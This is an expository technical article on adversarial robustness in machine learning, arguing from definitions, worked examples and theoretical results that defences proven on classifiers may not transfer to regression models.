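# Why adversarial robustness results may not transfer between classification and regression

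## Background: small input changes, two kinds of prediction and the main defences

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model's predictions stay acceptable when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The field developed around image recognition, where researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a model switch from a correct label to a wrong one, often with high confidence. Researchers have since built most defences for image recognition, and they score them by counting wrong labels. Many models in use instead predict a quantity, such as a price, a steering angle or a quality score. A defence that keeps labels correct may not keep these quantities close to correct, and researchers have studied this much less.

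### Labels and numbers

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the usual distinction between classification, which has discrete outputs, and regression, which has continuous ones. A classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a spam filter sends each message to either the inbox or the junk folder. A regressor returns a real number, such as a property website's estimate of a house's value, or a vector of real numbers.

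Classification and regression are more similar than they may sound. A neural classifier usually computes a real-valued score for every label, then returns the label with the highest score. It therefore contains a continuous function, but its last step, which a regressor doesn't have, discards most of the detail in the scores.

Clean error is the error on unaltered inputs. For the spam filter, it is the share of messages put in the wrong folder, and for the house-price model, it might be the average squared difference between the estimate and the sale price. Adversarial error is the largest error an attacker can cause with the changes available to them. When the model predicts a number, this definition must also specify the reference value for measuring the error.

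### What the attacker may change

An attacker who can replace the whole input can get any answer, so a robustness claim must include a limit on the changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this limit as a set $S$ of allowed perturbations around each input, called the perturbation set. It usually contains every change up to a fixed size $\varepsilon$, measured by a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number.

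*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the three norms in common use. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single component, so an attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ may change every pixel of an image by up to $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $L_0$ norm counts the components that change, regardless of how much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of what an $L_2$ limit of 1.0 allows, where 1.0 corresponds to the full range of pixel values, 0 to 255. The attacker could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

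For images, the norm is a proxy for human perception, which is hard to model directly. The set is meant to contain only changes that leave the right answer the same. Choosing the set is harder for tabular data. Floor area and number of bedrooms, for example, have different units, so a single $\varepsilon$ for both means little until they are on a common scale. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, did this by normalising every input with statistics from the training data.

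Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack they can at most send queries and read the answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence in place. All of these attacks happen after training, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data.

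### One gradient step, and many

Most experiments on both kinds of model use two attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced one of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

1. Run the model on the input $x$ and compute the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make small, against the true answer $y$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for every pixel or feature, the rate at which the loss would rise if that component rose a little. The parameters of the model stay fixed.
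3. Discard the magnitudes and keep only the signs.
4. Move every component by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign appears because the $L_\infty$ limit applies to each component separately. If the loss were linear in the input, the attacker would do best to change every component by the maximum amount allowed.

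Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If a linear function has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs and weights of average magnitude 0.01, changing each input by only 0.01 moves the output by 1. The calculation doesn't depend on a label, so it applies to the output of a linear regression as well as the score of a linear classifier.

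Real networks are not linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones. The attacker starts at $x$, or at a random point in the perturbation set, and takes a sign step of some smaller size $\alpha$. If the result lies outside the set, they project it back to the nearest allowed point, which for the $L_\infty$ norm just means clipping each component to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Then they compute a fresh gradient at the new point and go again:

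$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection onto $x+S$. The extra steps lower the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

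Neither method depends on the kind of output. Nguyen and Raff ran both against regressors by replacing the classification loss with the squared error $(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction.

### The defences that recur

**Adversarial training** means training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean inputs with the loss on their FGSM versions, while Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and stated the goal as a min-max problem, in which $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

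$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, still lists PGD training as the predominant practical defence.

**Penalties on sensitivity** add a term to the training loss that grows with the input gradient. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) minimise the usual loss plus $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trace the idea to double backpropagation, a 1992 method that used a quadratic loss, the standard loss for regression, so in this case the classification version is the adaptation.

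**Randomized smoothing** adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common label. For regression, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses the average output instead. The noise makes it possible to prove a bound, called a certificate, on how much any permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The defender estimates the relevant probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated, adjustable probability.

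**Purification** transforms the input before prediction to remove an attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The defender must add enough noise to mask the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the content the label depends on. Work on image-quality models uses the term more broadly, and *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) also counts simple operations such as rotating or flipping the image.

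**Defensive distillation** trains one network on the labels and then a second on the first network's output probabilities (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains the role of "temperature", a constant that makes these probabilities more even. The network's scores are divided by the temperature before the softmax, the layer that turns scores into probabilities. A plain regressor has no softmax layer, so distilling one requires changing the method.

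**Feature squeezing** coarsens the input, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. Xu and colleagues use it mainly to detect adversarial inputs rather than to correct the model's predictions on them. The defender compares the predictions on the original and coarsened inputs and rejects the input if they differ by more than a threshold.

Of these six defences, only smoothing comes with a certificate. The rest are empirical, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, the most anyone can report about an empirical defence is that a particular attack failed. These defences have a poor record. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM often had no effect on distilled networks because the gradients had shrunk to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow, but adversarial examples made against other networks still fooled them. DiffPure did better,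 though not as well as its first results suggested. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a related purification method, reports that a stronger adaptive attack cut DiffPure's robustness score from 71.29% to 45.83%.

### The argument for expecting transfer

Nearly all of this work is on classifiers. In 2018 Nguyen and Raff called attacks on regression networks "a critical yet understudied problem", and in 2026 Zhang and Frank still described the robustness of regression models as "less explored". *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov, 2025) overstates the gap when it says there are practically no publications on the subject, since it reviews ten itself.

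Where direct evidence is short, people reason from the classifiers. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for example, extends an evaluation of defences from classification to two regression datasets and concludes that its main findings hold in both settings. The reasoning behind such an expectation, written out, has three premises:

1. A defence that works on classifiers does so by making the model's output change less within the perturbation set.
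2. Large changes in output are what cause large regression errors under attack.
3. The cost in clean error stays small.

If all these premises hold, a defence that has worked well on classifiers should also limit a regressor's adversarial error, with drawbacks the user can accept. Each premise is plausible, and the following sections test them.

Several of these defences are designed to make the network's output change less when the input changes slightly. Papernot and colleagues say that defending against small perturbations requires reducing the variation of the output around the input, and they present distillation as a way to do so. Gradient penalties are designed to do much the same thing. There is also some evidence from trained networks, as *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the size of the loss gradient at the input separates robust image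 classifiers from vulnerable ones very well.

The link from output change to numerical error is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a regressor $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Then, as Nguyen and Raff note, a perturbation $\delta$ can move the prediction by at most $K\|\delta\|$. Add the error that was there already, and

$$|f(x+\delta) - y| \;\le\; |f(x) - y| + K\|\delta\|$$

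provided that the true value $y$ stays where it was. A steering model with a clean error of 2 degrees on some image and a constant of 10 degrees per unit of input change could be wrong by at most 3 degrees under a perturbation of size 0.1. Lower $K$ and the ceiling comes down.

Clean error matters in the same inequality because a model that returns one constant number for every input has $K = 0$, and no attacker can change its output, but its clean error makes it useless. A defence therefore has to lower the second term without raising the first by as much. In classifiers, the effect of adversarial training on clean error has varied. Goodfellow and colleagues saw clean error on handwritten digits fall slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% clean accuracy from ordinary training and 87.3% from training against PGD. A regressor's clean error is measured in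 the units of its target, such as degrees or dollars, and percentages of correct labels do not convert into those units.

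## What counts as an adversarial error when the output is a number

For a classifier, an attack either works or fails. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an altered input $x' = x + \delta$, with $\delta$ inside the perturbation set, is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Neither version needs a unit or a tolerance, because labels have no units and two labels either match or don't.

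A model with two inputs shows what this definition leaves out. Suppose the model computes the score $2a - b$, the input is $a = 1$, $b = 1$, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.1. The clean score is 1. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ gives $2(1.1) - 0.9 = 1.3$, and doing the opposite gives 0.7. A classifier that returns the sign of the score returns "positive" for every score in this range, so the attack fails. If the score instead predicts a quantity whose true value is 1, the attacker can cause an error of up to 0.3.

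For linear models there is an exact formula for this error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst case is the clean error plus the attack size times a norm of the weights. With an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ and weights $w$, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |f(x+\delta) - y| \;=\; |f(x) - y| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

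In the example the clean error is 0, and the second term is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$.

Multiplying both weights by ten makes the score $20a - 10b$. It is 10 at the same input, and the attacker can move it to anything between 7 and 13. The classifier is as robust as before, since the attacker would still have to move each input by more than 1/3 to make the score negative. The analysis of linear classifiers in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same property, that accuracy under attack does not depend on the length of the weight vector.

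Suppose a regressor correctly predicts 1, and an attack can move that prediction by up to 0.3. Multiplying the regressor's output by ten raises the prediction to 10 and the maximum movement to 3. If the target also grew tenfold, because the unit changed from centimetres to millimetres, the worst error is 3 millimetres, the same physical error as before. If the target is still 1, the model is wrong by 9 before any attack and by up to 12 under attack. The size of the error therefore depends on the unit and on the value the prediction is compared with.

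### Three reference values

Suppose a house 4 km from the nearest station sold for £400,000, and a model predicts £410,000. Someone changes the distance in the model's input to 3.5 km, and the prediction rises to £425,000. We can measure the error in at least three ways, and for each measure the adversarial error is the largest value that any permitted input change $\delta$ can produce.

1. **Deviation from the recorded target**, $|f(x+\delta) - y|$. The new prediction is £25,000 above the sale price.
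2. **Deviation from the clean prediction**, $|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$. The prediction has moved by £15,000.
3. **Deviation from the true value at the altered input**, $|f(x+\delta) - f^*(x+\delta)|$, where $f^*$ gives the true value for any input. If a new footpath really has shortened the walk to 3.5 km, and the house is now worth £409,000, the model is wrong by £16,000.

All three have counterparts in classification. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by whether they compare the model's label for the altered input with the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), the model's label for the original input ("prediction change"), or the true label of the altered input ("error region"). They note that the definitions extend to any loss function.

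Work on classifiers can usually ignore the differences between the three definitions, because they coincide when the model is correct at $x$ and the true label is the same at $x$ and $x'$. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that accurate classifiers and small perturbations mostly satisfy both conditions, so the definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. A regressor rarely satisfies either condition exactly. Its clean prediction almost always has some error, which makes the first definition differ from the second, and the true value may change slightly whenever the input does, which makes the third differ from the first.

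The choice of definition can decide whether a perfect model counts as robust. If the true value is $2a - b$ everywhere, the model in the example makes no error at any input, so the third quantity is zero, but the other two are still 0.3. Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions also disagree in a classification task where the true rule returns "yes" only if certain bits of the input are all 1. If a model has learned such a rule perfectly, no attacker can make it misclassify anything. Under the prediction-change definition, though, its robustness is finite, because an attacker can change the answer by flipping enough bits, about 10 on average for a rule that checks 20.

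### Matching the reference value to the attack

The right reference value for a prediction depends on whether the attacker changes the object itself or only the data describing it. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that predicts a diabetes patient's future blood glucose and recommends an insulin dose. The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth signal from the glucose monitor and replaces the readings. False readings do not change the glucose in the patient's blood, so the prediction should be compared with the reference value for the original readings.

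*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a homeowner who lies about the distance to the station. The lie doesn't change the house's location or value, so the old sale price is still a valid reference. But if a new footpath really has shortened the walk to the station, a higher valuation is partly correct, and comparing it with the old sale price counts the correct part of the increase as error.

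The third quantity is usually the hardest to compute. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error-region definition as typically not measurable, because nobody has labels for the altered inputs. Artificial tasks are an exception because their true labels can be computed from a formula, which isn't possible for house prices or medical outcomes. In one experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), sums over groups of inputs determine the true class, so the experimenters could recompute it after each attack.

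Deviation from the clean prediction can be measured without true values, which is convenient for unlabelled data. But it measures only stability, so a model that predicts the same value for every input gets a perfect score of zero, however inaccurate it is. An attack that moves the prediction from £410,000 to the correct £400,000 counts as a £10,000 error.

The recorded target has a different weakness, because it contains noise. Two identical houses can sell for different prices on the same day. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) therefore measures error from $f^*(x)$, the expected value at the original input, instead of the recorded $y$. Peng and Yang also point out that the two choices assume different attackers. An attacker who maximises the distance from $y$ has to know $y$, and a house's sale price usually doesn't exist yet when the attacker alters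 the listing. An attacker who maximises the distance from $f^*(x)$ needs only a good estimate of what such houses are worth. On average, the worst absolute error measured from $y$ exceeds the one measured from $f^*(x)$ by no more than the average size of the noise.

Peng and Yang also connect their measure to the clean prediction. Their result uses the sum of the average squared clean error, measured from $f^*(x)$, and the average of the largest squared change in prediction that an attacker can cause. The adversarial squared error, also measured from $f^*(x)$, always lies between one fifth of this sum and twice the sum. A model that is both accurate and stable is therefore robust in their sense. But the upper limit is ten times the lower one, so the result can't be used to rank two defences whose errors differ by, say, 30%.

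### The unchanged-target assumption

Regression experiments often assume that the recorded target is still correct after the attack. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a study of models that predict the emotions in music, the attack pushes the predictions as far as possible from the recorded annotations. Nguyen and Raff do the same with house prices and other targets. They admit in a footnote that the assumption is "not absolutely true" and say they make it for simplicity, since they don't know the function that generated the data. One of their datasets describes areas of Boston by 13 features, some of which presumably affect what the houses are worth, and the attacker may shift all 13 at once.

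In image classification, a person can confirm at a glance that an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which tests a model that both classifies and locates objects in CT scans, requires, as a separate condition, that the perceived content be the same before and after the attack. Most regression tasks lack this check. For example, a person can't confirm by looking that a house is still worth £400,000 and not £401,000.

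One way to make the assumption true is to forbid any perturbation that violates it. Donhauser and colleagues do this for linear regression by allowing only "consistent" perturbations, those at right angles to the true weight vector $\theta^*$, so that $\langle \theta^*, \delta \rangle = 0$. If the true function is $2a - b$, the attacker may raise $a$ by 0.05 and $b$ by 0.1, which leaves the true value unchanged, but may not raise one and lower the other. Any change in the prediction is then an error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) makes the same assumption for linear regression.

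Listing the consistent perturbations requires already knowing a great deal about the answer. Donhauser and colleagues say that training on them is equivalent to knowing the direction of $\theta^*$. The method therefore suits theory and simulated data better than real data such as house prices.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) instead allows the target to change. Each data point has an adversarial region, which can contain changes to the output as well as the input. A user who thinks a small change to a house could shift its true value by £5,000 can include that shift in the region. The resulting error is a cautious estimate, and it will be too high if the region combines input changes with value changes that would never occur together.

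### Direction and tolerance

All three quantities use absolute values, so they treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but attackers often want only one of the two. In Benfield and colleagues' example, the homeowner wants a higher valuation, so the attacker's target is $z = y + \nu$ with $\nu > 0$. The attacker alters the data to bring the prediction as close to $z$ as possible. This is the regression version of a targeted attack, but the attacker has to choose a distance as well as a direction.

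Counting errors in only one direction can change the result considerably. Suppose the model $2a - b$ still predicts 1 at the clean input, but the true value is 1.2. The attacker can push the prediction down to 0.7, an error of 0.5, or up to 1.3, an error of 0.1. If only overestimates do harm, the worst error is 0.1. A model that tends to predict low is partly protected against attacks that raise its predictions, but a two-sided error measure doesn't show this.

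In the glucose system, a prediction that is too high can lead to a fatal overdose of insulin. Elnawawy and colleagues score each attack by multiplying the squared change in the prediction by a severity coefficient. The coefficient is 64 when the attack turns a prediction of low glucose into one of high glucose, and 8 for the reverse, so the same change counts eight times as much in the dangerous direction. The researchers chose the coefficients themselves because they had no medical specialists to set them. The score also uses the clean prediction as its starting point, so an error in that prediction can give the attack the wrong coefficient.

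Users often care less about the exact size of an error than about whether it stays within a tolerance $\tau$, the largest deviation they accept. For a steering model, $\tau$ would be a number of degrees. An attack succeeds if it causes a deviation greater than $\tau$, so one can count successful attacks on a regression model as one would for a classifier.

However, the count depends heavily on the tolerance $\tau$. In the $2a - b$ example with a true value of 1, the attack fails if $\tau$ is 0.5 and succeeds if it is 0.2. If we multiply the weights and the target by ten, we must also multiply $\tau$ by ten, or the outcome may change even though nothing physical has changed. Counting successes also gives an error just above $\tau$ the same weight as one a hundred times larger.

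The tolerance should depend on how the prediction will be used, but researchers don't always set it that way. Campi and colleagues' model predicts a band of half-width $\gamma$ around a central value, and an error occurs when the true value falls outside the band. Training sets $\gamma$ together with the weights, balancing the width of the band against how many training points fall outside it and how far. So $\gamma$ reflects how closely the model fits its data, and the band may be much too wide for a user who needs a price to within £10,000.

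### Physical scale: an example from astronomy

Astronomers use regression to estimate a star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition from its spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength. In 2019 the astronomer David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar began a project on attacks against such models. Hogg's research blog post *finding adversarial examples* (2019) sets out two tasks: restating the idea of an attack for regression, and finding changes to a spectrum that have no physical importance. In another post, *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), he jokes that an attack on a classifier seems to count as successful when it embarrasses the people who developed the method, and asks for a better criterion.

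Ten days later, *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019) proposed three criteria. The change $u$ to the spectrum must be small in the $L_2$ norm. It must be at right angles to $v$, the direction in which astronomers expect the spectrum to change when the star's properties do. And it must move the prediction much further than a step of the same length along $v$ would. The second criterion resembles Donhauser and colleagues' consistent perturbations, but $v$ comes from physics instead of a known formula for the data. The third supplies a scale by comparing the effect of an irrelevant change with that of a relevant one. Hogg notes that the definition works only where people have an expectation for $v$ that doesn't come from the model under test, which is true for stellar spectra but not everywhere.

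In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues attacked three models with FGSM on 1,000 stellar spectra. They divided the root-mean-square error under attack by the error under random perturbations and called the result the sensitivity quotient. At a step size of 0.01, it was 6.92 for a linear regression, 6.93 for AstroNN (a Bayesian neural network) and 4.50 for The Cannon (a generative model). The Cannon predicts a spectrum from a star's properties, and is then fitted to an observed spectrum to estimate those properties. They concluded that generative models may be more robust, though they tested only one. They also described their attacks as much less successful than those known for image classifiers.

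Huang and colleagues wanted measures that reflect the physical properties of the predictions, but their quotient, the shift caused by an attack divided by the shift caused by random noise, has no physical unit. If random noise shifts one model's temperature estimate by 10 kelvin and an attack shifts it by 45, the quotient is 4.5. If the figures for another model are 1 kelvin and 7, its quotient is 7, although its estimate under attack is far closer to the original. The quotient also doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, just as a classifier's accuracy doesn't. With random changes spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, it is about 2.3 for both $2a - b$ and $20a - 10b$, although the largest shift in the prediction is 0.3 for the first and 3 for the second. The quotient can show that a model is unusually sensitive to chosen changes compared with random ones. An astronomer deciding whether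 an estimate is still good enough to use needs the error in kelvin and a tolerance in the same unit.

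## Why a classifier can ignore small changes and an accurate regressor often cannot

A classifier only has to keep its score on the right side of a boundary, while a regressor has to return the right number. This makes it unsafe to assume, as the argument for expecting transfer does, either that a defence protects a classifier by making its output change less or that doing so adds little error on clean inputs.

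### Separated classes

Suppose every photograph of a cat is at least $2r$ from every photograph of a dog, and an attacker can change a photograph by less than $r$. An altered cat photograph is then less than $r$ from the original and more than $r$ from every dog photograph, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest class labels every altered photograph correctly.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call such classes $r$-separated. They prove that for such classes a score with a limited slope classifies perfectly under attack. With two classes, the score is

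$$f(x) = \frac{d(x, X^-) - d(x, X^+)}{2r}$$

where $d(x, X^+)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible input of the positive class, and $d(x, X^-)$ is the same for the negative class. The proof takes three steps.

1. Moving the input changes each of the two distances by at most the size of the move. The score therefore changes by at most $1/r$ times that size, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$.
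2. A positive input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so its score is at least 1. By the same reasoning, a negative input scores at most $-1$.
3. A change smaller than $r$ moves the score by less than 1, which is too little to reach zero. The sign, and so the label, stays correct.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether real image datasets have this property. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, while attacks in experiments usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they were 0.094 and 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. In each case the distance is more than twice the attack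 size, as the theorem requires.

However, the theorem applies to every image that could occur, and the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Even if a perfect classifier exists, it may not be possible to train one. The most robust networks that Yang and colleagues tested were much more accurate on training images than on test images. They conclude that robust training reduces clean accuracy because of current methods, not because the task requires it.

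### Margin and slope

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that this requirement doesn't severely restrict classifiers. The main argument starts with any network $g$ that computes a score for each label. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, then $f = g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so $f$ and $g$ return the same label for every input, clean or altered. They therefore have the same accuracy, and the same attacks succeed against both.

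They also prove that for practically any two-class classifier, however intricate its boundary, some 1-Lipschitz function has the same sign as the classifier everywhere. One such function is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a model can only memorise, and it reached 99.96% accuracy.

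The score of a 1-Lipschitz classifier also provides a certificate. To change the label, an attacker has to bring the score from $f(x)$ to zero, and the score can't change by more than the input does, so no change smaller than $|f(x)|$ can succeed. For a network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the corresponding guarantee is $|g(x)|/L$.

The ratio of a classifier's score to its Lipschitz constant can rise even as its output becomes more sensitive. Suppose one classifier gives an input a score of 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so it withstands any change smaller than 0.1. Another gives the same input a score of 6 and has a constant of 20, so it withstands any change smaller than 0.3. The second classifier's guarantee is three times as large, although the same perturbation can move its score twice as far. A defence can therefore protect labels by enlarging the margin, without making the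 output less sensitive. A regressor has no such margin, so if its output became twice as sensitive, an attacker could move it twice as far.

Rescaling doesn't work for a regressor either. Béthune and colleagues say in passing that 1-Lipschitz networks have an "obvious lack of expressiveness for regression tasks". Suppose the true value is $10x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. A 1-Lipschitz model's predictions can differ by at most 1, while the true values differ by 10, so the model must be wrong by at least 4.5 at one end. Multiplying its output by ten would let it fit the data, but would also multiply the effect of any attack by ten. A classifier that only has to decide whether $10x$ is above 5 can use the 1-Lipschitz score $x - 0.5$ and make no mistakes.

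The same example shows what happens when a defence flattens an accurate regressor. Suppose the model is the line $5 + k(x - 0.5)$, which has slope $k$ and passes through the middle of the data, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 0.1.

| Slope of the model | Largest movement an attacker can cause | Largest clean error | Largest adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
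| 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Halving the slope halves the attacker's influence but triples the largest adversarial error, because the clean error rises much more than the attacker's influence falls. The flatter line also has a larger average error over evenly spread inputs, and would have a smaller one only if the attacker could move $x$ by more than 0.25, a quarter of its range. Flattening is more useful when the model is steeper than the true relationship, because it can then reduce sensitivity without reducing accuracy.

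### The error that no regressor can avoid

Even the perfect model in the table, with slope 10, has an adversarial error of 1. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove that no model can have a smaller error. They measure error as the largest difference, over all inputs, between the prediction at the altered input and the true value at the original input. Their proof starts from the altered input the model receives and works backwards.

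1. Fix an altered input $x'$. The original could have been any input from which a permitted change leads to $x'$. Call this set of possible originals $N(x')$.
2. Let $M$ be the highest true value in $N(x')$ and $m$ the lowest.
3. The model has to return one number for $x'$, whichever original it came from. Whatever the number, it is at least $(M - m)/2$ away from either $M$ or $m$. The midpoint of the two achieves exactly this distance.
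4. The attacker chooses the $x'$ for which $M - m$ is largest.

The smallest worst-case error that any predictor $\hat f$ can achieve is therefore half the largest variation of the true function $f$:

$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{x,\,\delta}\,|\hat f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\max_{x'}\Big[\max_{x \in N(x')} f(x) - \min_{x \in N(x')} f(x)\Big]$$

If the true value is $10x$ and an attack can change $x$ by up to 0.1, a model that receives 0.5 could have been given any original input between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true value is between 4 and 6. The best answer is 5, which may be wrong by 1. More training data or a larger network would not reduce this unavoidable adversarial error, because the attack has removed the information that distinguishes one original input from another.

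When classes are far enough apart, a classifier can avoid all errors from small input changes, but a regressor on the same data may not be able to. Suppose that $x$ only takes values from 0 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 1, and that the input can change by up to 0.1. A classifier that decides whether $10x$ is above 5 can avoid mistakes because its classes are 0.3 apart. A regressor that predicts $10x$ can't avoid error. If it receives 0.2, the original $x$ was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the true value is between 1 and 3, and even the best prediction, 2, can be off by 1. The regressor could reach zero error only if the true value were constant within each group, as a class label is.

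Peng and Yang's formula also shows how much clean error the best protection adds. For the line $10x$ it adds none, except near the ends of the range, because the midpoint is the true value. But suppose the true value jumps from 0 to 10 at $x = 0.5$. For altered inputs near the jump, both values are possible, so the best answer is 5. The model then returns 5 for unaltered inputs there too, and is wrong by 5 on all of them. Peng and Yang note that this error doesn't disappear, however small the attack becomes. In general, the midpoint is at most half the variation away from the true value, so the clean error it introduces is no larger than the unavoidable adversarial error.

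### Learning from limited data

So far we have assumed that the true function is known, but in practice a model has to estimate it from noisy examples. Peng and Yang turn their proof into a procedure that fits an ordinary regression, then replaces each prediction with the midpoint of the highest and lowest fitted values within the attacker's reach. They show that the worst-case error of this procedure is at most the worst-case clean error of the original fit plus the unavoidable error. No method can have a worst-case error below the smallest attainable clean error or the unavoidable error, whichever is larger. The best attainable rate, the speed at which error shrinks as data grows, is therefore the ordinary rate plus the unavoidable error.

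In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with 200 training examples, the midpoint procedure reduced the adversarial error of a standard local regression from 0.0273 to 0.0221. A ridge penalty on the local slopes, which they describe as an approximation to adversarial training, reduced it only to 0.0271. They explain that the penalty limits how much each local fit varies, but not how much neighbouring fits differ.

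In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang extend the result from the worst input to the average one. For squared error, the best rate is

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where $r$ is the size of the attack, $n$ the number of training examples and $d$ the number of input features. The exponent $\beta$ describes the smoothness of the true function. A function with a bounded slope has $\beta$ of at least 1, while $\sqrt{x}$, which is infinitely steep at zero, has $\beta = 1/2$.

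With $\beta = 1$ and two features, the rate is $r^2 + n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 examples make the data term 0.01, and an attack of size 0.1 adds another 0.01. With 100 million examples, the data term falls to 0.0001, but the attack still adds 0.01. More data therefore keeps improving accuracy on clean inputs, but past a certain point it no longer noticeably reduces the error under attack.

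The best rate doesn't always require a special defence. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* derives the same kind of two-part rate for Sobolev spaces, which measure smoothness differently, and shows that neural networks can achieve it with ordinary training if training stops early enough. The proof applies to an idealised network because it uses the neural tangent kernel, a simplified mathematical description of how very wide networks learn.

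### Fitting the training data exactly

Stopping early matters because large networks can often fit their training data exactly, including the noise. Suppose every house in a neighbourhood has a true value of 5, but one house in the training data sold for 8. A model that fits the data exactly predicts 8 for that house. An attacker who can change a neighbouring house's input features to match that house's makes the model predict 8 instead of 5, an error of 3.

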